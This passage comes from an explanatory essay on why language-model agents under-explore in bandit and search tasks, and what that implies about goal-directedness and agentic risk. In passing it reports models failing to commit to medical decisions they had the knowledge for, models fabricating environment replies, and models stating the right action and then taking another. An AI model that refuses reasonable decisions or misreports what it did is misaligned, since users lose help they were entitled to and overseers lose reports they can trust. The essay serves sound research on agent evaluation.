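# What language-model exploration failures imply about goal-directedness and agentic risk

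## What exploration is and how language models fall short at it

In the study of decision-making, exploration means giving up some expected immediate reward to choose an action for what it may reveal. Exploitation means choosing the action that looks best on present evidence. A doctor exploits by giving every patient the treatment with the best record so far, and explores by giving some patients a less-tried treatment to find out whether it works better. When the same choice comes up repeatedly, neither approach works well alone.

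Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need to explore when developers run them as agents in unfamiliar environments. An agent picks an action, sees the result and picks again, sometimes for many steps with little supervision. These agents often settle on an early option and stop looking for better ones. This is called under-exploration, which means exploring less than would serve the stated goal in the given number of steps. The cause is still unsettled, and it matters for how soon AI agents will be able to work alone and how much harm they could do.

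### A bandit with two buttons

Suppose a machine has two buttons. Button A pays one coin on 60% of presses and button B on 50%, but the player doesn't know these rates and has 50 presses. This is a bandit task, named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. In a bandit task, the player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the chosen option's payoff. Statisticians have studied such problems since the 1930s, and *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) gives clinical trials and online advertising as typical uses. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes the difficulty as balancing the option that has paid best so far against others that might pay more in future.

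The number of choices the player has left is the decision horizon, here 50 at the start. The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward lost compared with always taking the best option. Over T choices it comes to

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{j(t)}$$

where μ* is the average payoff of the best option and μ_j(t) the average payoff of the option taken at choice t. Each press of B adds 0.1 coin to the regret, so a player who presses B 20 times and A 30 times has a regret of 2 coins, however the luck fell.

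The simplest strategy is greedy choice: press each button once, then always press the one with the higher average so far. This can leave the player stuck on the worse button, however long the game lasts. With probability 0.4 × 0.5, or one in five, A pays nothing on its first press and B pays a coin. A's average is then zero and B's can never fall to zero, so the greedy player presses B for the rest of the game. The regret is 49 × 0.1 = 4.9 coins, and over 5,000 presses it would be about 500. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this failure to motivate deliberate exploration. Greedy choice can still do well in some settings with very many options, where *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that it comes close to the lowest achievable regret because it does some exploring without being designed to.

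Greedy choice has several standard remedies. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes the explore-first method, which tries every option during an initial period and then exploits what it has learned. The upper confidence bound method (UCB) adds a bonus to each option's average payoff and takes the option with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as an option is tried more often. Thompson sampling draws a random guess at each option's payoff from the player's current beliefs and takes the option with the highest guess. With UCB or Thompson sampling, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of choices, whereas greedy choice can lose a fixed amount on every choice. A player with only one choice left has nothing to gain from exploring, because there is no later choice in which to use what it learns.

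### Early tests on bandits

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave the problem to three language models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's Llama 2. Their main bandit had five buttons, one paying 60% of the time and the others 40%, and usually ran for 100 rounds. They varied the prompt, the text that sets the task, in five ways: whether its story was about buttons or advertisements, whether it hinted at the need to explore, whether it gave the history as a raw list or as the number of tries and average reward for each option, whether it asked for one option or a probability for each, and whether it invited written reasoning before the answer.

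The only combination that explored reliably was GPT-4 with the hint, the summarised history and written reasoning. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button early on and never chose it again in more than 60% of its 500-round runs. The summary mattered even when the hint and the reasoning were kept. In 200-round games, GPT-4 ignored the best button for the whole second half in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% with the raw list. These are roughly one and five runs out of 40, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

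On an easier bandit, with four buttons and a wider gap between their payoffs, GPT-4 mostly behaved like a greedy player. On the harder one, with the plainest prompt, it took the best-looking button in only 52% of rounds, less often than UCB (76%) or Thompson sampling (62%), yet it still stopped choosing the best button in half of its 100-round runs. This play was too erratic to be greedy but too uneven to be random. Krishnamurthy and colleagues then looked at single decisions, showing GPT-3.5 histories of 30 rounds and recording its next choice. The results depended heavily on which player had produced the history. Even UCB's rate of greedy choices ranged from 55% to 84%, and two prompt designs that failed over full games fell within the range of the sound algorithms. Single choices are therefore weak evidence of whether a model explores too little, and judging that requires looking at whole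 runs.

Later models still show this pattern on small bandits. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model assign each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two helpers, who answered correctly 60% and 50% of the time, the same odds as the two-button machine above. Over 30 runs, GPT-4, GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, tended to give nearly all the questions in a given run to one helper, often the worse one. GPT-5 spread its choices somewhat more. The prompt included a reminder that a rarely tried helper "may be underexplored", but did not give the number of rounds.

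Favouring the wrong helper made little difference in this test, losing at most 5 of an expected 30 correct answers. The better helper was also hard to identify. Even after 25 questions to each, the difference between their success rates would have a standard error of about 0.14, which is larger than the true gap of 0.1. Qwen2.5-7B's behaviour is harder to excuse when the gap was wider. It still frequently sent almost all the questions to a helper that was right only 10% of the time when the other was right 50% of the time.

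### Three search tasks with traps

In a bandit, every exploratory choice risks some reward. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) removed most of that risk. Its models had a fixed budget of queries, and the reward was the best value found at any point in the run, so a poor query only used up one query. The prompt stated the budget and the aim of finding the maximum, and each reply gave the number of queries remaining.

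In HillSearch, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10, and each query reveals the curve's height at one position. The main instance has seven low hills, the tallest of height 5, and one narrow spike of height 20. A model that settles on the tallest low hill scores about a quarter of the maximum. The prompt includes a warning that the curve may have many local peaks. The baseline, a few lines of code, uses 80% of its queries on random points spread evenly over the range and the rest on points close to the best one found.

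TreeSearch hides values on the nodes of a branching graph. The model sees the graph's shape but can query only nodes next to ones it already knows. Six gateways lead from the root, each opening onto five long chains. Three gateways are traps whose values start at 2, rise by 1 per step for six steps, and then rise by 1 only every fourth step. Values at the other three start at 1 and rise by 4 on every step, up to the tree's maximum of 45. The baseline picks the next node at random, favouring those whose parent had a high value.

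The goal in MaxSatSearch is to set 15 on/off switches so that they satisfy as many of 120 hidden conditions as possible. Eighty of these are copies of one condition, which is met only when four particular switches are all set correctly. A setting that fails it can score at most a third of the maximum. No other condition involves those four switches, so getting only some of them right doesn't change the score. A random setting satisfies the repeated condition one time in 16. The baseline uses half its queries to try random settings, then flips one switch at a time in the best setting found. With 48 queries, the 24 random tries alone have a 79% chance of satisfying the repeated condition at least once.

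The models scored below these baselines almost everywhere, often by a wide margin. With 36 queries, GPT-5 averaged 0.58 of the maximum on TreeSearch, compared with 0.94 for the baseline. It averaged 0.85 against the baseline's 0.94 on HillSearch, and 0.68 against 0.77 on MaxSatSearch. The table gives the rewards with 48 queries, used either in one continuous run or in four separate runs of 12.

| Model | Reasoning mode | HillSearch, one run | HillSearch, best of four | TreeSearch, one run | TreeSearch, best of four | MaxSatSearch, one run | MaxSatSearch, best of four |
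|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-4B | no | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | no | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 nano | minimal | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | minimal | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
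| GPT-5 | minimal | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 nano | yes | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 mini | yes | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Baseline | – | 0.97 | – | 0.96 | – | 0.84 | – |

Only the last three model rows used reasoning mode, in which a model reasons privately at length before it answers. GPT-5 ran with reasoning effort set to minimal, although every model could write a short reason before each query. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, as GPT-5 mini did worse with it on HillSearch and TreeSearch, but the table tests longer reasoning only in small models. The scores are averages over 40 to 100 runs, with standard errors of roughly 2 to 6 percentage points for the single runs, so small differences between models mean little.

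JafariRaviz and colleagues traced how Qwen2.5-7B used its query budget. On HillSearch, it spread its first few queries across the curve and then clustered later ones around a local peak. On MaxSatSearch, it changed only a few switches at a time, and in some runs it found a good setting and kept resubmitting it until the queries ran out. On TreeSearch, it entered a branch and followed it to the end, whether or not the branch was good.

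The tree's structure allows a rough check on whether other models did the same. A searcher that picked a gateway at random and followed one chain down for 36 queries would end at 45 half of the time and at 15 the other half, for an average reward of 0.67. All ten model rows at that budget lie between 0.53 and 0.75. A better plan would use only 22 of the 36 queries. The first twelve would cover the six gateways and one node below each, where the good chains are at 5 and the traps at 3, and the next ten would reach the bottom of a good chain. The prompt states that neighbouring values differ by at most 4, so a searcher could tell that a chain rising by 4 is climbing as fast as the rules allow.

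Two features of the design limit what the scores can show. First, the tasks contain deliberate traps, easy early finds that lead nowhere, so a habit of following the first promising lead is bound to do badly. The same habit might do well where early promise is a good guide. Second, the researchers chose the baselines' parameters with the tasks in view, whereas a model reading the prompt for the first time has no information about narrow spikes or stalling chains. The baselines did not need precise tuning, however. The HillSearch baseline beat all the models with any share of evenly spread queries from 50% upwards, and the MaxSatSearch baseline did so with any share of random settings from 30% upwards. On 50 further instances of each task, with 48 queries, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.23, 0.66 and 0.42, while the baselines averaged 0.75, 0.92 and 0.77. The HillSearch baseline scored lower on curves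 it had not been set up for, but the gap remained.

When JafariRaviz and colleagues varied the number of queries for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 mini, the models fell further behind the baselines as the budget grew, because their rewards rose more slowly.

### The gain from splitting one budget

The oddest result of the study is in the right-hand column for each task in the table. Splitting a budget of 48 queries into four separate runs of 12 and keeping the best result raised GPT-5's reward on TreeSearch from 0.63 to 0.94 and GPT-5 nano's on HillSearch from 0.31 to 0.74. An optimal searcher could not gain from splitting, because one long run could make all the same queries within the same budget and could also use early results to choose later queries. A single run can make the same queries on the tree because each short run explores a set of nodes connected to the root, so the combined set is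 connected to the root too.

The gain therefore measures how far the long runs fell short of good use of their queries. JafariRaviz and colleagues describe when splitting helps. Let q(x) be the chance that a run with budget x succeeds. Dividing the budget among p runs pays when

$$1 - \left(1 - q(x/p)\right)^p > q(x)$$

This happens when success is rare and extra budget brings diminishing returns. Suppose the chance of success grows with the square root of the budget, and a full run succeeds 20% of the time. A half-length run then succeeds 14% of the time, and at least one of two such runs succeeds 26% of the time.

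On TreeSearch, splitting the query budget into four runs gave the models fresh starts, which they rarely made for themselves once they had entered a chain. Four random picks of a gateway will include at least one good one 15 times out of 16, and 12 queries are exactly enough to reach the bottom of a good chain, so four runs of descending blindly from a random gateway would average 0.95. Eight of the ten model scores are between 0.91 and 0.96. With 36 queries in total, each run gets only nine, too few to reach the bottom, and the scores drop back to between 0.60 and 0.71. Splitting did not help on every task, since GPT-5 gained almost nothing on HillSearch and did slightly worse on MaxSatSearch.

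A fresh start also removes the long record of past queries, which might mislead a model. To test this, JafariRaviz and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-7B in a single run but replaced its history at intervals with a summary. With 48 queries, the best summary schedule for each task raised reward from 0.33 to 0.62 on HillSearch, from 0.71 to 0.82 on TreeSearch and from 0.45 to 0.66 on MaxSatSearch. The summaries added no new data, but they did include advice. The HillSearch summary listed the unexplored gaps and raised the possibility that the previous agent had got stuck, and the TreeSearch summary included a warning against blindly continuing the last path. The improvement could therefore come from the tidier record, the advice, or both.

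### Three explanations

The same early commitment could arise in three ways.

- The weak-pursuit explanation holds that models could explore more but do not apply themselves fully to the goal, which would make the failures a sign of low goal-directedness (how far a system uses the capabilities it has towards a given goal).
- The mistaken-assumptions explanation holds that little exploration is sensible given what the model assumes about the decision horizon, the scoring or the options.
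- The inability explanation holds that models try to explore but cannot yet find or choose the informative actions.

Forecasts of what agents will be able to do depend on why models explore poorly. If models misread the task, a clearer prompt may be enough, and today's scores understate what the same models can already do. If they lack the skill to explore, progress depends on whether training supplies it, and ordinary training may not. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to complete tasks cut its average exploration coverage in three text environments from 28.5% to 18.8%. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) attributes poor exploration to the usual aim of finishing a task in as few interactions as possible. This account fits both explanations, since such training could leave a model with a false assumption that it must limit its steps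 or simply without practice at exploring. If models have the skill but pursue their goals weakly, a test of the skill alone will overstate what they achieve when working on their own.

Agentic risk is the risk of harm from AI systems that act over many steps with little supervision. Weak pursuit is the most reassuring explanation with respect to this risk, because an agent that pursues its given goals weakly may also pursue a harmful goal weakly. A model that stopped early only because it misjudged the number of steps is not reassuring in this way, since it might search thoroughly for any goal once it had the right number. Inability to explore would limit harmful and useful plans alike, but only while it lasted.

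## The case that models only weakly pursue the goals they are given

Exploring in these tests takes little skill. A model only has to name a neglected button to try it, or pick another gateway to leave a stalled chain on the tree. According to the weak-pursuit explanation, a model that doesn't take such an easy and useful action, even though the prompt states the goal it would serve, is not fully pursuing that goal.

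Evidence that a model only weakly pursues its goal must show that the model can do better than it does. Low scores alone are not enough, since a poor chess player may try hard and still lose. Comparing a model's performance with abilities it has shown elsewhere gives better evidence. Models do some jobs worse as part of a larger task than in isolation, and they sometimes work out the right action and then take a different one.

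### A score that allows for ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". Earlier definitions did not separate effort from ability. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn (2024), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Language Models*, defined it as the ability to steer the world towards a particular outcome, which takes both intention and competence. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, asked how much better an agent's behaviour fits near-optimal pursuit of some reward than it fits random choice. A clumsy but determined agent would score low on either definition. Everitt and colleagues use this formula instead:

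$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

R is the return, the total reward earned on the task, and 𝔼 is the average over many runs. π is the model's behaviour, π₀ is random choice, and π_c* is the best behaviour possible for an agent with the model's capabilities c. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated the model's capabilities.

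Suppose a model has to stack the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15.0 cm on average. The model's towers average 16.5 cm, and with full use of its capabilities they would average 17.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15.0) / (17.5 − 15.0) = 0.6. A second model builds towers of the same height, but it measures blocks too poorly to average more than 16.5 cm. Its score is 1 because it makes full use of its capabilities.

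The full-use return is hard to determine because nobody can observe a model at full effort. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by splitting the task into subtasks, testing the model on each one alone, and simulating how an agent that performed this well on each subtask would do on the whole task. In their version of the tower task, the blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall and the model cannot see their heights. It can measure any block, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. They tell the model in the prompt that several readings give a better estimate and that it can take any number of them.

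The matching subtask asks for the height of a single block, and the researchers record the error in the model's answer. The simulation takes the true block heights from a real run, adds a randomly drawn recorded error to each, and stacks the two blocks that then appear tallest. For example, blocks of 9.0, 8.5 and 8.0 cm with errors of 0, −0.4 and +0.3 cm would appear to be 9.0, 8.1 and 8.3 cm. The simulation would stack the first and third, giving a tower of 17.0 cm instead of the possible 17.5 cm. The full-use return is the average true height of the tower over 10,000 such simulations.

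This method probably overstates how strongly models pursue their goals. If a model also doesn't try its hardest on the subtask, it looks less capable than it is, which lowers the standard for the full task and raises its score. The method therefore detects weak pursuit only when the model tries harder on the subtask than on the full task.

### Block-stacking in early 2025

Everitt and colleagues used four tasks. Information Gathering is the two-block tower task described above. In Cognitive Effort, the prompt gives the heights, and the model only has to state how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible. In Plan and Execute, the model must also build the towers step by step, with a 20% chance that a random action replaces its own and a 20% chance that a stray Wikipedia passage appears in the reply. The Combined task is the same, except that the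 model must also measure the blocks.

The researchers tested eight models, each on 30 random set-ups of every task and subtask, using three, four and five blocks. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. The researchers also tried reasoning mode but excluded those runs because the models often made up the environment's replies. The scores therefore describe models from early 2025 or earlier, without the long private reasoning that later became common.

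Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings of each, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them.

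A model that takes fewer readings may still be trying to do the task well. In another run, with four blocks, the same model measured the two tallest-looking blocks four times each and the other two once each, and built the best possible tower. Measuring a clearly short block again doesn't help find the tallest two. Everitt and colleagues reply that most models failed to arrange the blocks optimally, so taking fewer readings did hurt their performance.

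However, skipping repeat readings lowers the score only slightly on the two-block tower. With five blocks, an agent that measured each block once and stacked the two that looked tallest would average about 17.2 cm, compared with 17.5 cm under perfect knowledge. Taking one reading per block instead of many would lower the score only to about 0.9. A score far below that on this task must have another cause, such as leaving blocks unmeasured or ignoring the readings.

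The building step gives a cleaner comparison. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built a specified pair of towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, yet they did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but no more than their subtask results predicted, so their goal-directedness scores were high. This fits the weak-pursuit explanation, which predicts that the model most able at a step will not always be the one that makes the fullest use of its ability.

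A larger task also produces a longer conversation, and models often perform worse as a conversation grows. Everitt and colleagues tested for this effect in the three Gemini models by leading them through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, then asking them to build the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they received the whole task at once, though Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse in some of the long conversations.

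### A stable trait, slightly open to encouragement

If weak pursuit is a property of a model, the same models should score low on different tests. The ranking was roughly the same across all four tasks, and it roughly matched the results of a separate test of persistence. In that test, a model had to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell once it reached a certain height. The model could then give up or start again. The GPT and Claude models that scored higher on the main tasks were also more likely to rebuild, but the Gemini models, three of the eight, did not fit this pattern. Ranking the models by their median number of readings in the height subtask also gave a similar order, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

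The agreement is less impressive because the main tasks share blocks, subtasks and even the measurements used to set the standard. Everitt and colleagues suggest testing models on hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before treating goal-directedness as an established trait. Newer models show some sign of stable habits. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most settled on a single solution or performed poorly, while people explored gradually, and repeated runs of one model differed little. But the models chose their own goals, so the experiment cannot show how hard they work for a goal that someone else sets.

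Everitt and colleagues also added a line to the prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. On the two-block tower, the first line raised performance and the second lowered it, most clearly with five blocks. The improvement is stronger evidence that the model had unused ability, since any agent can do worse on request. Even so, the encouraged model stayed far below the return estimated for full use of its abilities. Either a sentence in the prompt has little effect on effort, or lack of effort explains only part of the gap. The test covered one model on one task, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

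### Greedy choice and copying

The weak-pursuit explanation also draws on bandit experiments, where the useful action is even simpler. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each model played 64 bandits for 50 rounds. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average and the two larger ones tried 6.5. The count stopped rising after about ten rounds. Without written reasoning before each choice, all three tried only about 2.5. They mostly kept pressing the best button they had tried.

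When numbered options replaced the coloured buttons, the largest model tried almost nine out of ten. The task was no easier, so the model had evidently been able to try more buttons before. This supports weak pursuit over lack of ability as the explanation, though it would be odd for effort to depend on labels.

With 20 coloured buttons, the largest models tried only nine, but this isn't clear evidence that they explored too little. The 9- and 27-billion-parameter models finished the 50 rounds with lower regret than UCB, the method that adds a bonus for rarely tried options. UCB has to press every button once before it can use what it has learned, which takes 20 of the 50 rounds. Schmied and colleagues consider 50 rounds enough for ten buttons but too few for 20.

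A second habit, frequency bias, is choosing whatever option appears most often in the history. Schmied and colleagues showed the models histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row and recorded the next choice. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, although another had given higher rewards. The largest did so 14% of the time and mostly chose greedily instead. The researchers suspect that this copying is left over from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue existing text. Copying does not depend on rewards, so some of a small model's apparent lack of effort may be imitation.

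### The knowing-doing gap

The most direct evidence of unused ability is the knowing-doing gap, in which a model states the right action and then takes another. To measure it, Schmied and colleagues told the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB method, calculate each button's value from the history, and act on the result. They counted the reasoning as correct if the button with the highest calculated value matched the true top-valued button.

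The reasoning was correct in 87% of decisions. In those cases, the model took the top-valued button only 21% of the time. It took the greedy option 58% of the time and some other button in the remaining 21%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89% for correct reasoning and 64% for greedy choices, so the figures are approximate.)

The definitions make this result stronger evidence about exploration than the percentages alone. UCB gives an untried button an infinite value so that the player tries every button once. Schmied and colleagues define the greedy option as the button with the highest value among those already tried, so it can differ from the top-valued button only while some button is still untried. In all of those 58% of cases, the model had correctly worked out that it should press an untried button next, but it pressed one it had already tried.

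Some researchers attribute the gap to a missing skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a failure to carry out a method that the model can state correctly, and recommends handing the method to an external program that runs code. That explanation fits cases where the model loses track partway through a calculation, but in the bandit test the model had already calculated correctly and only had to repeat the name of the winning button. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that a model may know the right policy and still be unable to pick actions at random in the right proportions. This could impair Thompson sampling, which depends on random draws, but not UCB, which involves no chance.

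Smaller models often fail earlier, when working out which option is best. *PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the UCB test on Qwen2.5-7B with three options instead of ten. The model reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of decisions and acted on that reasoning in 41.6% of those, not much above the 33% expected from random choice. A version trained to read scientific papers efficiently reasoned correctly in 16.5% of decisions and acted on that reasoning in 50.3% of those. Most of this model's failures came from not knowing the right option, so they are weak evidence about effort.

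### The gap in newer models

More recent work finds the gap in much stronger models, though in other kinds of task. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models had to infer hidden problems, such as a failing supplier or a congested port, from weekly figures. With each order, they also had to write down what they believed was happening, which let the researchers grade beliefs and actions separately.

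The models detected 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. Deb and Krishnan scored the models' costs on a scale where 0 matches a simple ordering rule that ignores all the warning signs and 1 matches a program that makes statistically ideal inferences from the same weekly figures. The four models scored between −0.23 and 0.62, and two did worse than the simple rule. In the scenarios with long-lasting congestion, every model ran out of stock in 34% to 43% of the weeks whose problems it had correctly diagnosed. Part of that rate reflects the severity of those weeks, since the worst problems are also the easiest to notice.

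Weak pursuit can explain the shortages, because a model that makes a half-hearted effort may see a problem and do too little about it. It cannot easily explain the two worst scores. The models with those scores ran out of stock least often in the weeks when they had diagnosed a problem. They acted on their diagnoses, but their records suggest that they lost money because they overestimated what protection was worth and paid too much for it. The ideal program also had an advantage, since it used the exact probabilities behind the simulation, while the models had only a description in words.

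Two further studies suggest that the gap narrows when models reason before acting. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognise that a question needs an outside tool and whether they then call one. On tasks that always needed a tool, the standard version of Qwen3-235B recognised the need but failed to call a tool more often than it called one without recognising the need, by 42.58 percentage points. In the reasoning version, the difference was only 1.96 points.

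Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through a small grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They estimated the model's beliefs from its internal activity and its preferences from its past moves, then calculated how much value each move lost compared with the best move given those beliefs. The average loss was 0.467 when they forced the model to move before reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. These losses are rough estimates, because the estimated preferences predicted only 45% of the model's moves in unfamiliar positions even after reasoning. In three examples where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately.

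Reasoning could help because it amounts to greater effort or because it supplies a step that the model can't perform without it, so Okcu and colleagues say that their measurements do not identify the cause of any particular failure. The tool-use result is also a reason for caution about using older scores as evidence of weak pursuit. The models in the bandit and block-stacking tests wrote out short reasoning but ran without a trained reasoning mode, and the gaps measured there may be much smaller in models that use one. None of these later studies repeats Everitt and colleagues' calculation on current models.

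### What reinforcement learning changed

If the models in the bandit tests had unused ability, rewarding good results might bring it out. Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the reasoning and choices that lead to higher rewards. The models played bandits from a pool of 512, learning from the payoffs and from a penalty for replies that named no valid button.

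Regret fell in both models. Compared with before training, the smallest model at first tried fewer of the ten buttons, but by the end the share it tried was about 12 percentage points higher. It also copied less when the history contained at most ten repetitions, choosing the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%, but it still copied heavily after long repetition. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, its average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

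The trained models still explored less than UCB, and how much less depended on what the training rewarded. Giving them an extra point for each button they had not yet tried in that game raised the share of buttons tried from about 50% to 70% and lowered regret further. Training on UCB's choices brought the smallest model's regret close to UCB's. With no extra training, the largest model almost matched UCB when a rule made it press every button once at the start. That model could therefore use information well once it had it, and fell short only because it did not choose to collect it.

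Schmied and colleagues conclude from the last result that the models struggle to explore. A defender of weak pursuit would reply that pressing each button once takes little skill. The training results fit both readings, because reward can teach a model a new habit or bring out an ability it already had. They are evidence against a fixed limit on exploration in models of this size. Reward can also favor less exploration. Chen et al. (2026), in *When Greedy Wins*, found that agents trained to imitate UCB outperformed it by adopting greedier versions of the method, so choosing more greedily served the goal better on the bandits they tested.

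### Poor planning as another cause

A model may score low on goal-directedness because it can do every part of a task but fails to combine them correctly, not because it pursues the goal weakly. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes this doesn't happen. They read the models' logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, such as measuring the blocks before comparing arrangements. The Gemini 1.5 Pro run described above is also evidence against this explanation, because the model wrote that more readings were needed.

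Other details strengthen the planning objection. In every task except Information Gathering, the researchers had to add a hint before all the models reliably understood that their first arrangement might not be the best. Without it, some would have stopped at their first idea, which is the failure at issue. Leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one ruled out the effect of a long conversation, but it also supplied the plan. It told the model when to measure each block and left it to judge only when each estimate was good enough. The better results could come from being given a plan as easily as from greater effort.

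In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tested how gpt-oss-20b navigates grids. They showed the model the whole grid, partly to remove any need to explore. When part of a grid was hidden, even leading models wandered back and forth, and the researchers could not tell weak goal-directedness from a lack of ability. Inferring weak pursuit from poor results is therefore least secure in exploration tasks. Models that say they intend to explore and then do it badly add to the doubt. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and questions whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively at all.

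### Competing trained goals

A model may also hold back because it is pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained their models to keep answers short and finish tasks promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. On the two-block tower, all the readings after the first on each block together add about 0.3 cm, and even a mild trained preference for finishing quickly could outweigh that. They compare this to how people and animals balance a task against saving energy, and they regard the score as a valid measure of how hard a model works for its given goal whether or not it has such a preference.

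Other tests show traces of such competition. Arike, Donoway and Hobbhahn had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo run a simulated business for profit. GPT-4o generally did better, but it did poorly when the most profitable choices were illegal or went against the company's values. The researchers suggest that its training to avoid harm was responsible. Here a low score for pursuing profit reflects restraint that developers intended.

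Caution may have a similar effect on medical decisions. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested recent models on cancer cases and found that they had the relevant knowledge but did not commit to a decision in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases, depending on the model. This gap was largest in the most cautious models, at 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus, and smallest in Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which committed more readily but often to the wrong treatment. A wrong medical decision can do far more harm than a recommendation to consult further, so closing the gap completely might make a model less useful.

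Competing goals could plausibly explain why models pursue a given goal weakly. They are also consistent with the modest effect of encouragement, since one line in a prompt may not outweigh a preference built up over long training. Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard models worked for the goal in the prompt, and they note that goals acquired in training would need separate tests. A model that stops exploring because it learned to finish quickly may be pursuing the goal of finishing quickly as hard as it can. Its low score would then be poor evidence of how persistently it would pursue any other goal acquired in training.

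## The case that exploring little is sensible given what the model assumes

An agent that pursues its goal as hard as it can may still stop exploring early, because the value of trying something new depends on facts it often has to guess. According to the mistaken-assumptions explanation, models choose sensibly given their guesses, but the guesses are wrong for the task.

### When trying a new option pays

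Suppose option A always pays 0.6 coins. Option B also pays a fixed amount, but the player has to try it once to learn what that amount is. Before trying it, the player believes B pays 0.9 coins with probability 1/3 and 0.3 coins with probability 2/3. This initial belief is called the player's prior.

The first try of B pays 0.5 on average, which is 0.1 less than A. The player then takes the better option for the remaining N − 1 choices, which pay 0.9 with probability 1/3 and 0.6 otherwise, or 0.7 on average. Compared with taking A all N times, trying B first gains

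$$0.5 + 0.7(N-1) - 0.6N = 0.1N - 0.2$$

Trying B is therefore worthwhile only when N exceeds 2. If the player thinks B has only a 5% chance of being good, the first try averages 0.33 and later choices average 0.615. The gain is then 0.015N − 0.285, so N must exceed 19. In general, if B is good with probability p, N must exceed 1/p − 1. A player that always takes A may be assuming that it has few choices to make or that B is unlikely to be good, and we can't tell which from its choices alone.

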